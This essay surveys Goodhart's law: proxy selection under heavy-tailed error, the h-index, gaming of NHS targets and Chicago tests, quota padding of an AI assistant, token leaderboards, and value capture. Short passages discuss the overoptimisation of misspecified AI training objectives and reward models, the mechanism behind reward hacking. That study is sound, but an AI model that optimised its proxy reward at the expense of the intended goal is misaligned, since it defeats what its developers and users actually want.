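If an applicant scores 10 and errors are normal, a true value of 3 with an error of 7 is more than a billion times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 10, because an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 7. With power-law errors of the kind just described, an error of 7 is only about four times as likely as an error of 10, but a true value of 3 is still 90 times less likely than a true value of 0. The applicant is then almost certainly an ordinary person with a very large error. Her expected true value is 5 with normal errors but about 0.4 with power-law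 errors, and with power-law errors it would be about 0.04 for somebody who scored 100.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of those who pass a threshold falls back to the average of all applicants as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and true value has no ceiling, the expected true value rises without limit. In the first case, the firm ends up no worse off than if it had chosen applicants at random, so "catastrophic" is a strong word for that result in this setting.

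Among the top scorers, better applicants can have lower scores on average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows this for a goal that lies between 0 and 1 and an error that follows a power law. Suppose the pass mark is 10. An applicant worth 1 needs an error of at least 9 to pass, and an applicant worth 0 needs at least 10. Under the power law used above, errors above a large minimum average 1.5 times that minimum. So the good applicants who pass have an average error of 13.5 and an average score of 14.5, while the bad ones average 15. As the firm raises the pass mark, the people it hires get better at first, then worse, until they are no better than the average applicant.

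A measure's correlation with a goal reveals little about how well it will work under strict selection. Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors, a measure that correlates at 0.99 with the goal is unsafe for selecting fewer than about the top 14%. If the errors are normally distributed, by their formula a firm could use a measure with the same correlation to pick one applicant in 50 billion before the relationship weakens. They also find that strict selection improves the measure when true values have a heavier tail than errors, because the highest scores then nearly always belong to people who deserve them.

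Selecting by a measure can be worse than choosing at random when the size of the measure's error depends on the true value. An investor who ranks funds by reported profit faces a similar problem. Honest managers report roughly what they earned, but a fraud can report anything, so the top of the list may consist mostly of frauds. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection gets stricter, even though the errors average zero at every level of true value.

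Majka and El-Mhamdi examine the dependence between goal and error more systematically. When the two are jointly normal, a measure that starts with a positive correlation to the goal continues to help as selection gets stricter. But in another of their examples, the goal has an average of 1 and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is small. On one version of their formulas, the measure correlates with the goal at about 0.65 overall, a level many employers would welcome. Among candidates who score above 30, however, the goal averages less than 0.0001. In this example a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, so knowing that heavy tails are dangerous is not enough.

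These theorems are about invented distributions, and there is little evidence about real ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends content to users, in which the designers underestimate how habit-forming the content is. Across 100,000 settings, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The best setting scored 56,539 on the goal, while the setting that scored highest on the measure reached only 986 on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not present this as compelling evidence that the law applies in practice. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which are programs that score an AI system's answers, and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed.

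In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a stronger conclusion for general-purpose AI. They argue that because nobody can write down everything people want from such a system, nobody can know how the errors in its training objective are distributed or predict where further optimisation starts to do harm. They regard harm as a plausible default and want a limit on optimisation. The argument about what nobody can know is persuasive, but treating harm as a plausible default goes further than the theorems, which show that harm is possible under certain conditions, not that those conditions are usual. The argument also matters less for a firm that hires people, because the firm can watch how its top scorers do the job and find out roughly how wrong the test was.

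### The h-index

The h-index is a rare case of a popular measure in science that can be checked against an outside standard over several decades. The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed it in 2005. A scientist's h-index is the largest number h such that they have published h papers with at least h citations each, so someone whose five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 citations has an h-index of 4. Universities and funders soon used it in hiring, promotion and grants. At first it seemed to work well. *The Hirsch index* reports that Hirsch found in 2007 that it predicted future performance better than several simpler counts.

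Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, studied 1,000 highly cited researchers each from biology, computer science, economics and physics. For each year, they ranked the researchers by h-index and by scientific awards, such as Nobel Prizes and membership of national academies. They measured how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship. In physics, it stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010, then fell to 0.00 by 2019. The average across all four fields fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019.

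The timing fits Goodhart's law, since a stable relationship collapsed once people had something to gain from the number. But Koltun and Hafner did not test for gaming, and they associate the decline with changes in authorship. The highly cited physicists in their data had an average of 121 co-authors per paper in 2004 and 952 in 2019. Large experiments list every member of the team on every paper, so thousands of people share the same high h-index. The author lists are long because the experiments need thousands of people, and joining one takes so much work that few physicists would probably do it just to raise their h-index.

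That cannot be the whole explanation, because the decline remained when Koltun and Hafner left out researchers who averaged more than 100 co-authors. Smaller teams have grown too. Some of that growth reflects real collaboration, and some may come from colleagues adding one another's names to papers, an easy way to raise everyone's score. Their data cannot show how much comes from each. Other traditional citation measures also became less reliable, although the h-index's reliability fell furthest in physics.

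The choice of researchers may also have contributed to the decline. Koltun and Hafner picked people who were highly cited in 2019 and traced them back to 1990, when many were not yet highly cited. By 2019 the sample therefore resembled the best scorers in the hiring example, among whom the correlation fell from 0.71 to 0.30. This would produce some decline even if nothing else had changed, but probably a gradual one, and the drop in physics took less than a decade. The h-index also has design faults. *Becoming metrics literate* points out that two scientists can swap places in the ranking after publishing the same number of new papers with the same citations. But that was equally true in 2005, so it can hardly account for a later decline.

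Koltun and Hafner recommend h-frac, which divides each paper's citations among its authors before calculating the index. A physicist with 100 papers, each with 100 citations and 1,000 authors, has an h-index of 100 and an h-frac of 0. The average agreement between h-frac and awards was 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019. This is good evidence that co-authorship was distorting the h-index, but weaker evidence that h-frac would remain reliable as a target, since few universities have yet used it to decide promotions. One advantage of h-frac is that adding a colleague's name to a paper would reduce the credit left for the other authors.

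### When a targeted measure stays good

Counterexamples to the popular wording of Goodhart's law are easy to find. *two versions of goodhart law* (2013), a blog post, observes that people drive less when petrol becomes more expensive. A government can use this regularity to reduce driving by taxing petrol. The tax works because it changes the price, which was causing the behaviour, and because drivers gain nothing by pretending to respond.

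A measure is safest as a target when people can raise it only by achieving the goal. If a council pays a swimming teacher for each child who swims a length in front of an examiner, the teacher has to teach children to swim. A written test on water safety would be easier to coach for. Even with the swimming test, the teacher might turn away slow learners or skip life-saving, a problem economists study as multitask incentives.

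It also helps if faking is difficult or risky and the pressure is mild, since the amount of faking depends on both. Suppose the first point a hospital adds to its score honestly takes 1 unit of effort, the second takes 2, and so on. Faking a point is always equivalent to 4.5 units, counting the risk of getting caught. A manager who needs four more points will earn them all honestly, while one who needs ten will earn four and fake six. With the higher target, the score rises by ten, but patients gain no more than they would have from the lower one, and the score becomes a worse guide to how the hospital is doing. If inspectors raise the burden of faking to 8.5 units per point, the manager who needs ten will earn eight and fake two.

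The example assumes that faking does not take staff away from patients. If it does, the tougher target leaves patients worse off than the milder one. The example also suggests why a target can work well for some years and then fail without any change in the rules or the staff's character. The staff make the easy improvements first, and after that gaming the target takes less effort than improving further.

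"Law" is therefore too strong a word for Strathern's version. Goodhart's "tend to" is easier to defend, and so is Campbell's claim that the danger grows the more people use a number. The four-hour A&E figure meets the conditions only in part, since hospitals can raise it by treating people faster, but also, easily, by moving patients to a short-stay ward when they don't need it. The effect of such a target depends on how hard ministers push and how closely anyone checks.

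## How people game targets, and how often

Management writers noticed long before Goodhart that people neglect whatever their employer does not count. V. F. Ridgway's 1956 article on the harmful side effects of performance measurement described an employment office that judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they completed. The interviewers completed many interviews but spent little time finding people jobs. Steven Kerr, an American management scholar, gave the problem its best-known name in the title of a 1975 article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but promote people for research. Kerr blamed employers for the problem because he thought staff who respond to such rewards are behaving sensibly.

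When a bonus for one part of a job leads workers to neglect another, the employer often can't reward the neglected part as well because nobody can measure it. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that the employer's best choice in that case can be to pay no bonus at all.

### A teacher with forty hours

Suppose a teacher works 40 hours a week and divides them between skills that a test covers, such as arithmetic, and skills that it does not, such as designing an experiment. Her pay is

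a + b × (test result)

where a is a fixed salary and b is a bonus for each mark. Each hour of tested teaching adds one mark. The crucial assumption is that the cost to her depends only on her total hours, so an hour of arithmetic tires her exactly as much as an hour of experiments.

If b, the bonus for each hour of arithmetic, is zero, the teacher has no reason to favor arithmetic or experiments and will split her time however the head asks. But if b is even a penny, she gains a penny for every hour she moves from experiments to arithmetic and loses nothing, so she teaches only arithmetic.

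To measure what the pupils lose, suppose the benefit from each kind of teaching is the square root of the hours she spends on it, so that the first few hours do the most good. Their total benefit is √20 + √20, or about 8.9, if she spends 20 hours on each, but only √40, or about 6.3, if she spends all 40 on arithmetic. A larger bonus might persuade her to work longer, but she would have to teach arithmetic for more than 80 hours a week before her pupils were better off than under a flat salary, so the best b is zero.

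In this example, the bonus helps the pupils of a less willing teacher whenever it more than doubles her hours. If she would otherwise work only ten hours, split evenly, the benefit is 4.5, and a bonus that gets her to spend 40 hours on arithmetic raises it to 6.3. So the case against bonuses is strongest for people who would do a decent amount of work anyway, in jobs where nobody can measure some of the important parts.

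The all-or-nothing result also holds only if the teacher does not care which kind of teaching she does. If she cares about her pupils' benefit, she divides her time more evenly, but this protects them less as the bonus grows. Suppose she values each unit of their weekly benefit as much as £20 of pay. With a bonus of £1 a mark, she spends 28 hours on arithmetic and 12 on experiments, and the pupils lose about 2% of the benefit. At £5 a mark, she spends about 38 hours on arithmetic and two on experiments, and they lose 14%.

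### Five ways to raise a number

Bevan and Hood collected examples of gaming from the English NHS of the early 2000s. Ministers gave each trust a star rating that combined about 50 kinds of target, published the results, and could dismiss the managers of trusts that did badly. The examples cover most of the ways people raise a figure without improving what it is meant to measure.

| Method | What people do | Example |
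|---|---|---|
| Effort substitution | Move staff and time to the work that counts | A hospital cancels follow-up eye appointments so that it can see new patients in time |
| Selecting easy cases | Avoid people who will spoil the figure | Surgeons hesitate to operate on high-risk patients |
| Shifting dates | Change when the clock starts, or what falls within the measured period | GP surgeries refuse to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead, so that nobody waits longer than that |
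| Bunching at a threshold | Do just enough to pass, then stop | Ambulance services reach 75% of urgent calls in time and go no further |
| Falsifying records | Enter something untrue | Ambulance staff record a response of over eight minutes as under eight |

An auditor who compared the records with events would catch the falsified ambulance times and little else, because every other entry is true. Selection can be especially hard to detect. If about 2% of heart surgery patients die, a surgeon with 100 patients a year expects two deaths, and a third raises the rate by half. If the surgeon turns away one very sick patient, the published rate improves, and the patient's death is counted under another surgeon or not at all.

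Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, do not count effort substitution as gaming. This is fair to a teacher who drops experiments to teach more arithmetic, since her pupils do get better at arithmetic. But they miss the experiments whether or not the substitution is called gaming.

Bunching can be evidence of the other methods, but it can also come from honest work, since people hurry when a deadline is close and a target is meant to make them hurry. Bunching can also be a precaution. Soviet factory directors aimed to beat their plan by about 5% and never by 25%, because a 25% surplus would have led the planners to raise the next year's quota.

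### Answer sheets in Chicago

Falsification is the easiest kind of gaming to define, and the best-known attempt to count it is *Rotten Apples* (2003), by the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt. They searched several years of pupils' answers to standardised tests in Chicago's public schools for classrooms that showed two signs of cheating together. One was an unusual jump in scores that disappeared the following year, when the pupils had a different teacher. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as an identical run of answers from many pupils in the same class.

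A temporary jump in a class's scores may be luck, and pupils who have learned the same method may make the same mistakes. But good teaching should leave pupils with lasting knowledge, and there is no reason for it to produce matching strings of answers. Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. They call this a minimum because their method would miss anyone who varied the answers. Cheating also responded strongly to fairly small changes in the stakes.

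The school system later let them test the method by retesting some classes under supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classes they suspected, but held up in classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers. That makes the estimate unusually trustworthy. But it covers only the crudest way of raising a score, and does not count the teachers who stopped teaching experiments.

### Ambulances and waiting lists

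The evidence from the English health service is more varied, though nobody has checked it as carefully. Since 1996 the government had wanted ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some services managed only 40%. Once response times counted towards star ratings, in 2002–03, even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

Inspectors then examined the recorded times. In an accurate record, the number of responses should fall fairly smoothly as response times get longer. Some services had a spike at eight minutes and a gap just after it. The inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" times to bring them under the limit. Trusts also logged very different shares of emergency calls as life-threatening, from under 10% to over 50%, so the percentages of calls meeting the target were hardly comparable.

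The National Audit Office reported in 2001 that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records, although in some cases junior staff were only following bad procedures. The Audit Commission, another public auditor, then spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three.

Bevan and Hood conclude from such studies that a significant minority of organisations gamed their targets, from 7% to 33% depending on the study. The lower figure matches the three trusts out of 41, and the upper one matches the ambulance services. They admit that they cannot estimate a rate for the whole service, because nobody audited the data systematically and much of the evidence came to light by chance. A news item from Hood's university, Oxford, *Professor Christopher Hoods research on results targets cited*,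 describes a newspaper article that credited Bevan and Hood's paper with finding that managing by targets "always creates gaming", a much stronger claim than its evidence supports.

In the worst case they report, a hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling follow-up eye appointments, without falsifying any records. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years, and that is probably an undercount.

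### What happened to the patients

According to official figures, almost nobody in England in March 2003 had been waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment. The share of waiting patients who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. But English hospitals had strong reasons to understate waiting times, so the comparison does not prove that patients got treatment sooner.

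Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, looked for better evidence in the records of patients whom hospitals had treated. England and Scotland had shared a health policy until 1999. From 2000 England cut its maximum wait in steps, from 18 months towards six, and threatened managers who missed it. Scotland started with a lower limit of 12 months but put little pressure on managers to meet it. The researchers compared how waits changed in the two countries, assuming that they would otherwise have moved in parallel.

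The average wait in England fell by 13 days relative to Scotland, and the 90th-percentile wait, which only one patient in ten exceeds, fell by 55 days. English hospitals also admitted 11% more planned patients than the Scottish trend implied, without admitting fewer emergencies. Patients did not cluster just below the waiting-time limit. The limit fell every year, so a patient whom a hospital left just under it in March would be over the next one.

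Death rates after admission did not rise either. Among emergency heart attack patients, deaths within 30 days fell by 2.1 percentage points relative to Scotland, from rates that averaged about 16%. The target covered planned operations, so it should not have affected these deaths. Something else was probably also improving faster in England than in Scotland, and it may account for part of the fall in waits.

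Propper and colleagues found that hospitals had manipulated their waiting lists. A hospital could suspend patients, which stopped the count of their waiting time, or remove them. A hospital under heavy pressure from the target admitted about 400 more patients a quarter than one under little pressure, suspended about 70 more and removed about 180 more. Some suspensions and removals were proper, since patients die, get treatment elsewhere or are too ill for surgery. The researchers thought the practice probably did little harm because outcomes had not worsened, but they acknowledged that their measures covered only patients who received treatment. A hospital's death rate therefore excluded anyone it removed from the list and never treated.

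Kelman and Friedman studied the four-hour A&E target using data from all 155 English hospital trusts. They found large improvements in waiting times between 2003 and 2006, and no evidence of any of the harmful side effects that critics had predicted.

Yet staff were clearly working to the four-hour limit. VoxEU reports that in 2011–13 more than 10% of patients left major A&E departments in the ten minutes before the limit. If departures were spread evenly over the four hours, about 4% would leave in those ten minutes. The spike is compatible with Kelman and Friedman's result, because a nurse who hurries at three hours and fifty minutes may be doing what the patient needs. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) argues that constraining doctors with the target saved lives. However, the target began everywhere at once and no earlier data exist, so researchers have to estimate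 what waits would have been without it.

Hospitals have also had to ensure that 92% of patients waiting for planned treatment have waited no more than 18 weeks. Medical Xpress (2023) describes a study in which suspiciously many trusts landed right at the target. The clustering vanished when the pandemic put the target out of reach for most trusts. The researchers suspect that trusts near the target try to meet it while those far from it don't, but they did not study motives.

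Evidence on quality of care is mixed. OHE, a health economics research organisation, summarises a study of 161 English trusts in which shorter waits were associated with more readmissions, possibly because hospitals sent people home too early, but also with larger patient-reported improvements in health. In *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009), Bevan, who had done as much as anyone to document the gaming, answered no, because he believed targets had brought real improvements in care.

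### Two hundred questions a month

Most of this research infers gaming from its traces, because researchers could not watch what staff did to reach their targets. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) could see almost all of this behavior, because the large Chinese medical-device company they studied kept the text and time of every query its staff sent to an internal AI assistant.

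The company opened the assistant to its sales, research, technical and administrative staff in March 2025. It could help a salesperson prepare for a hospital visit in about ten minutes instead of 40 to 60, but only 14.8% of employees tried it in the first month. So from 31 March the company required about 5,000 people to send at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who missed the target got a formal warning the first time and faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for missing it again.

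The order got people to try the tool. By the end of April, 46% of employees had used it at least once, and by the end of June, 59.1% had. But users aimed for the monthly target. Each month, about 12% of them sent exactly 200 queries, and 95% sent no more than 220. Staff sent about 3% of the month's queries each workday in the first half of the month, rising to 7–8% in the last few days. Overall, 31% of queries either repeated word for word an earlier query by the same person that month or had nothing to do with work.

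Gong and colleagues used an AI model to judge which queries concerned work, and its judgments agreed well with those of human readers on a sample of 1,000. Even so, 31% is only a rough measure of gaming. Some employees may have repeated a question in the hope of a better answer, which would inflate the figure. But the count would miss a duplicate with one word changed, or a sensible question about a product the employee already knew well. The true share of padding seems more likely to be above 31% than below it.

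In July headquarters cut the target from 200 to 100 because branches had complained that meeting it took too much time. Headquarters had not looked at the queries. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and local offices disagreed about whether the memo was binding. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July, eight more switched by December, and 15 kept enforcing the old target all year.

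This muddle let the researchers compare branches that had switched to the lower target with branches that had not. Suppose average use falls from 100 queries to 65 in a branch that has switched, and from 100 to 94 over the same months in one that has not. Anything that affected the whole company, such as fading novelty, should show up in both branches, so the lower target accounts for 29 of the 35 lost queries.

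The lower target reduced queries by an estimated 29 or so per employee per month, or 30% of the average. About 26 of these, or 90%, were repeated or off-task. Other work-related queries fell by less than three, which could be chance, although the data are also compatible with a fall of up to 14. Across all branches with the lower target, repeated or off-task queries made up 18% of the total instead of 31%. Users still bunched, with 11% sending exactly 100 queries in a month, but a quarter now sent more than 110.

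Staff whose counts had been close to 200 reacted most. They cut both kinds of query, including about 20 work-related ones a month. Either they gave up some useful habits, or many of the queries that looked work-related had also been padding. Everyone else sent about 13 fewer poor queries and 14 more good ones, so their total hardly changed.

Monthly sales rose by 7% among the 500 or so sales staff for whom the researchers had figures. This is the most striking result but also the least certain, because the staff came from only eight branches and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 14%. An effect of 7% is also hard to explain. If each query takes two minutes, sending thirty fewer a month saves only an hour. Gong and colleagues separately measured how sales varied with the number of poor queries, and those figures imply that the drop in poor queries would raise sales by only about 0.7%.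 Perhaps staff had been rushing to fill their quota at the end of the month, just when they needed to close deals, but there isn't enough data to tell.

The branches did not switch at random. Those that acted on the memo promptly may have had more attentive managers, who could have raised sales in other ways. But neither a branch's size nor its earlier use of the assistant predicted when it switched, and sales in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

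A more basic limit is that the 200-query order reached every branch on the same day, so the researchers cannot prove what it achieved. First use jumped so soon after the order that the rise is hard to credit to anything else, but people who try a tool once may not go on to use it well. The study also doesn't identify the best target, because the company never tried 50 or abolished the requirement. Gong and colleagues do not claim that lower targets are always better, and think that one set too low might fail to get people started. The order seems to have been worth giving, but 200 queries seems too many.

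### Token leaderboards

People can stop once they reach a target of 200, but a ranking has no such stopping point. In 2026 some American technology companies began to rank staff by their use of tokens, the small pieces of text that an AI model reads and writes. Employees called the resulting competition "tokenmaxxing".

People Matters' *Meta launches AI leaderboard to track employees, then shuts it down* describes a board called "Claudeonomics" that covered the 250 heaviest users and awarded badges such as "Token Legend". Meta's staff used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. One person used 281 billion, an average of more than 100,000 a second, so most of those must have come from programs running unattended. The count does not show whether these programs did useful work. Meta closed the board within days. It called the board "a fun way for people to look at tokens" and said it was closing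 it because someone had shared the data outside the company, but did not mention gaming.

Amazon wanted over 80% of its developers to use AI every week and displayed their token use on internal leaderboards. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which relays a *Financial Times* report, quotes an employee who said that some colleagues used an in-house tool just to raise their token count. Officially, the numbers played no part in performance reviews, but another employee said managers were looking at them. According to Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026), Amazon scrapped the scheme in May.

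A few anonymous quotations cannot show how many people did this, but they suggest that a company can provoke gaming without offering any official reward, if staff believe their managers are watching. The company also pays directly for the computing used on pointless tokens.

### How common, and how costly

These studies don't give a single rate because they variously count classrooms, organisations and queries, but the lowest rate is, understandably, for the riskiest behaviour. A Chicago teacher who altered answer sheets risked her career, and serious cheating turned up in about one classroom in twenty. An ambulance service that shaved a few seconds off a response time ran less risk, and a third of services seem to have done it. At the Chinese company, asking the same question twice broke no rule, and almost a third of all queries were repeated or off-task. Only a minority seems to commit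 fraud, even when jobs depend on the number, but padding that breaks no rule can become normal within weeks.

How often people game targets is a poor guide to how much harm they do. Falsifying a response time corrupts a statistic but doesn't change when the ambulance arrived. The cancelled eye appointments may have happened at only one hospital, yet people went blind. Effort substitution probably does the most damage, because it takes something away from particular people. Since nobody was measuring what they lost, the loss may never appear in any figure.

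Critics who list such cases ought to set them against the benefits, which were large in England, where thousands of patients waited weeks or months less for an operation. Defenders say little about the people whom hospitals took off the lists. On present evidence, the English waiting-time targets did more good than harm, though not by as much as the official figures implied. Gaming also made it harder to tell whether the policy was working. Hospitals had reason to distort the figures they reported, so economists had to go through patient records from two countries.

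## How metrics change what people value

Employees at the Chinese medical-device company who asked an AI assistant the same question twice still knew what the assistant was for. They wanted to close sales or get home on time, and they padded their counts so that headquarters would leave them alone. Other people come to want the number itself. Martin (2026), a journalist who covers board games, admits to a mild case in *Book Review*. For a while, he raced through the easiest lessons on the language app Duolingo just before midnight to extend his streak. He was hardly learning anything, and nobody was paying him or threatening him with a fine.

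Gaming a metric and coming to value it look alike from outside, but offering the person a trade would show the difference. A salesperson who padded her count would happily give it up for a closed sale. If Martin would have refused a month's real progress in the language to keep his streak, the streak had replaced the language as his goal.

### Nguyen's three conditions

This replacement is what Nguyen calls value capture. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, begins with a couple who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps, on a long European holiday with a relative of his. They turned down the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached the day's goal. He doubts that they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. On his definition, value capture happens when:

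1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. Their surroundings, often an institution, present them with an explicit version of some value, which is typically simplified, standardised or quantified.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in that area of life.

The third condition excludes many ordinary uses of numbers. Suppose a man who feels stiff after years at a desk aims for 8,000 steps a day because "feel better" is hard to act on. If he checks every few months whether he does feel better, and is ready to drop the target if he doesn't, the step count remains a proxy under his control. The definition also doesn't cover an applicant who wants to work on immigration reform and looks for a well-ranked law school because she will need the influence, as long as she would accept a lower rank for better training in activism.

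Nguyen distinguishes two kinds of capture. In wholesale capture, people change how they describe their values, like someone who took up a career for joy and now says he is in it for the money. In application capture, people describe their values as before but take their criteria for everyday decisions from the metric. An academic may say throughout her career that she cares about truth and wisdom, yet judge each article by its citations and the journal's rank, and write more articles like the ones that scored well. Application capture is much harder to detect, because she would describe her values the same way before and after.

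Groups can be captured too. The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries by quality of life, and its compilers issued it with a long report on how much the ranking oversimplified. Drawing on the work of the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, Nguyen writes that governments largely ignored the report and became intensely interested in their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. A government can still want a high rank for its reputation, so this doesn't quite prove that the index changed anybody's values.

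### Why institutional numbers fit people badly

People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. A king who gave each soldier a hide would have treated them more equally than one who gave each ten acres. But only someone who knew the district could say how big a hide was there, while a distant office could use acres without that knowledge. Nguyen takes the example from Porter's *Trust in Numbers* and argues that all institutional metrics resemble the acre, because they have to stay the same from place to place and year to year. No institution could administer a policy of exercising until you feel warm and cheerful, though it may suit one person very well.

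Individuals have no such need for uniformity, and Nguyen thinks they lose something by accepting it. He draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who holds that people learn what to value by trying out a goal and noticing how life goes under it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He then started looking for elegant climbs that he could do with control, and came home from climbing trips happy. He learned from his boredom and interest which goal suited him. Someone who adopts an institution's metric unchanged stops using that information, and usually can't adjust the metric. Fitbit users, for example, can't change how the device counts steps.

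On this argument, a better metric would not solve the problem, because the stability that makes a number useful to an institution also makes it a poor personal value. But boredom doesn't always mean a goal is wrong. A medical student may find anatomy dull for a year and be right to persist, and wanting a good exam mark may be what gets her through. Nguyen shows that captured people give up a way of correcting their values, but not how well people use it when they keep it.

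### Why scores are harmless in games

In *The Score* (January 2026), Nguyen asks why scoring makes games enjoyable but is so deadening in institutions. He starts from the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game, quoted by Henderson in *The Beauty of Games and the Limits of Metrics*, as voluntarily taking on unnecessary obstacles for the sake of struggling to overcome them. Someone who took a car to the finish of a marathon would get there sooner but would not have run a marathon.

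A bridge player gets 30 points for a trick in hearts and 20 for one in clubs, and he cares a good deal about the difference for an evening. In an earlier book, Nguyen called this striving play, in which someone temporarily takes on the desire to win because trying to win is enjoyable. The points aren't meant to measure anything outside the game, and if the scoring makes the game dull, the players can choose another.

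Metrics give people the same pleasure as games do, that of knowing exactly what to aim for and how well they have done, and also make it easy to explain their choices to others. But institutions rarely choose metrics for the sake of the activity. In *The Score*, Nguyen blames four features of bureaucracy: mechanical rules, scale, interchangeable parts and control. Games also have mechanical rules and perhaps some interchangeable parts, but generally not scale or control. Scores also make people's aims converge. One of Nguyen's examples, according to Henderson's *Score-Keeping and Convergence*, is skateboarding, which became less about grace and more about height and the number of spins once professional competitions needed a winner.

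Reviewers have liked the book's account of games more than its strict contrast between games and metrics. Boing Boing's *Games matter because games don't matter, says a philosopher* (2026) quotes a review by the political theorist David Runciman, who finds the contrast too binary because the arbitrary rules that make games liberating can also make them stifling. Nguyen's own experience supports Runciman's point, since Nguyen took up the game of climbing voluntarily and its grades still made him miserable. His willingness to set the grades aside eventually protected him. In an interview, Audible's *Once you know “The Score,” you’ll see it everywhere*, he similarly worries that people no longer choose their own scoring systems, in games as well as at work.

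Martin objects that Nguyen counts too many things as scoring systems. He says that a list of countries by national income is not a verdict on them, though people often treat it as one. This does little to weaken Nguyen's argument, because value capture is about people who treat a figure in that way. Martin's other example is a bigger problem for Nguyen. Nguyen praises a board-game website whose serious users, he believes, care little about its overall ranking, but Martin points to the many publishers who advertise their games' positions in it.

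In *"Metrics create hermeneutical injustice"*, Henderson criticizes the claim in his title that metrics deprive people of concepts they need to make sense of their own experience. He calls the claim underspecified because it could be about all metrics or only some, much as "lions have manes" is true although lionesses have none. The same complaint applies to value capture, because examples show that it can happen but not how often.

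### Law school rankings

In Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, Nguyen recalls that he became a philosopher to think about the meaning of life, then grew so obsessed with journal and department rankings that he wrote philosophy that bored him. Beyond his own experience, he relies mainly on a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder.

*US News & World Report* began ranking law schools in the late 1980s. Espeland and Sauder started their research while many people who had worked in the schools before the rankings were still there to interview. They spoke to deans and to admissions and careers staff, and read online discussions among applicants. Several schools refused to take part, apparently out of anxiety about being studied. *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021) is a conversation in which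 they look back on the project.

Espeland and Sauder explain the rankings' effects by reactivity, the way people change their behaviour in response to being measured. Reactivity works partly through commensuration, since the magazine judged every school by one formula, including those that existed mainly to train lawyers for public service. It also works through self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose two schools are equally good and chance puts one ten places higher. Applicants with high test scores choose that school, and because the formula counts entrants' scores, the school earns its higher place the following year.

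Deans tried to resist the rankings but failed because they could not stop applicants from using them. A school that admitted poorer students with lower test scores fell in the rankings, then lost donations and applicants. Nguyen reports that most schools gave up their distinctive missions. They put more scholarship money into attracting high scorers, and some admitted weaker applicants as part-time students, whose scores did not count toward the rankings at the time. Associate deans knew colleagues who had lost their jobs over poor numbers.

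None of this shows that deans came to value the rankings. According to Ossandón and colleagues, the deans could talk at length about what was special about their schools, and felt frustrated that one number hid it. In November 2022 Yale's law school, which the magazine had always ranked first, stopped supplying it with data, and Harvard's and dozens of others followed. People who had adopted the ranking as their own goal would hardly have done that, although Yale had less to lose than most. The magazine kept ranking the schools, using public data and a revised formula.

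Nguyen agrees that the deans faced bad incentives and were not necessarily captured. His example of capture is the applicants. As he reads the study, most of them cared directly about rank and assumed that the top-ranked school was the best. The evidence about applicants matters most for his argument, but it is also the weakest. Employers care about rank too, so an applicant who thinks only of her career may make the same choice as a captured one. And people who discuss admissions online are probably more preoccupied with rankings than those who don't. A good test would be to ask applicants whether they would still prefer the higher-ranked school if a lower-ranked one led to the same jobs.

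### Mistaking the measure for the strategy

Accounting researchers have run experiments roughly like this on what they call surrogation, in which managers lose sight of what a measure represents and act as if the measure were the thing itself. Suppose a shop manager's strategy is to please customers, and a survey measures how pleased they are. She can train her staff, which customers would appreciate but which would barely show in the survey, or she can have cashiers ask for top marks. If her bonus depends on the survey, she may choose the second out of self-interest, without confusing the score with customers' satisfaction.

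*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) therefore tested whether people still favoured a measure after the bonus had ended, or when pursuing the measure would cost them money. They tended to, and this tendency was stronger when they had been paid on a single measure and weaker when they had been paid on several. In a second study, the same researchers found that managers who had helped choose the strategy were less prone to surrogation, though merely discussing it did not seem to help. Later experiments by Black and colleagues found that people can surrogate on a measure simply because they receive it, even when their pay does not depend on it.

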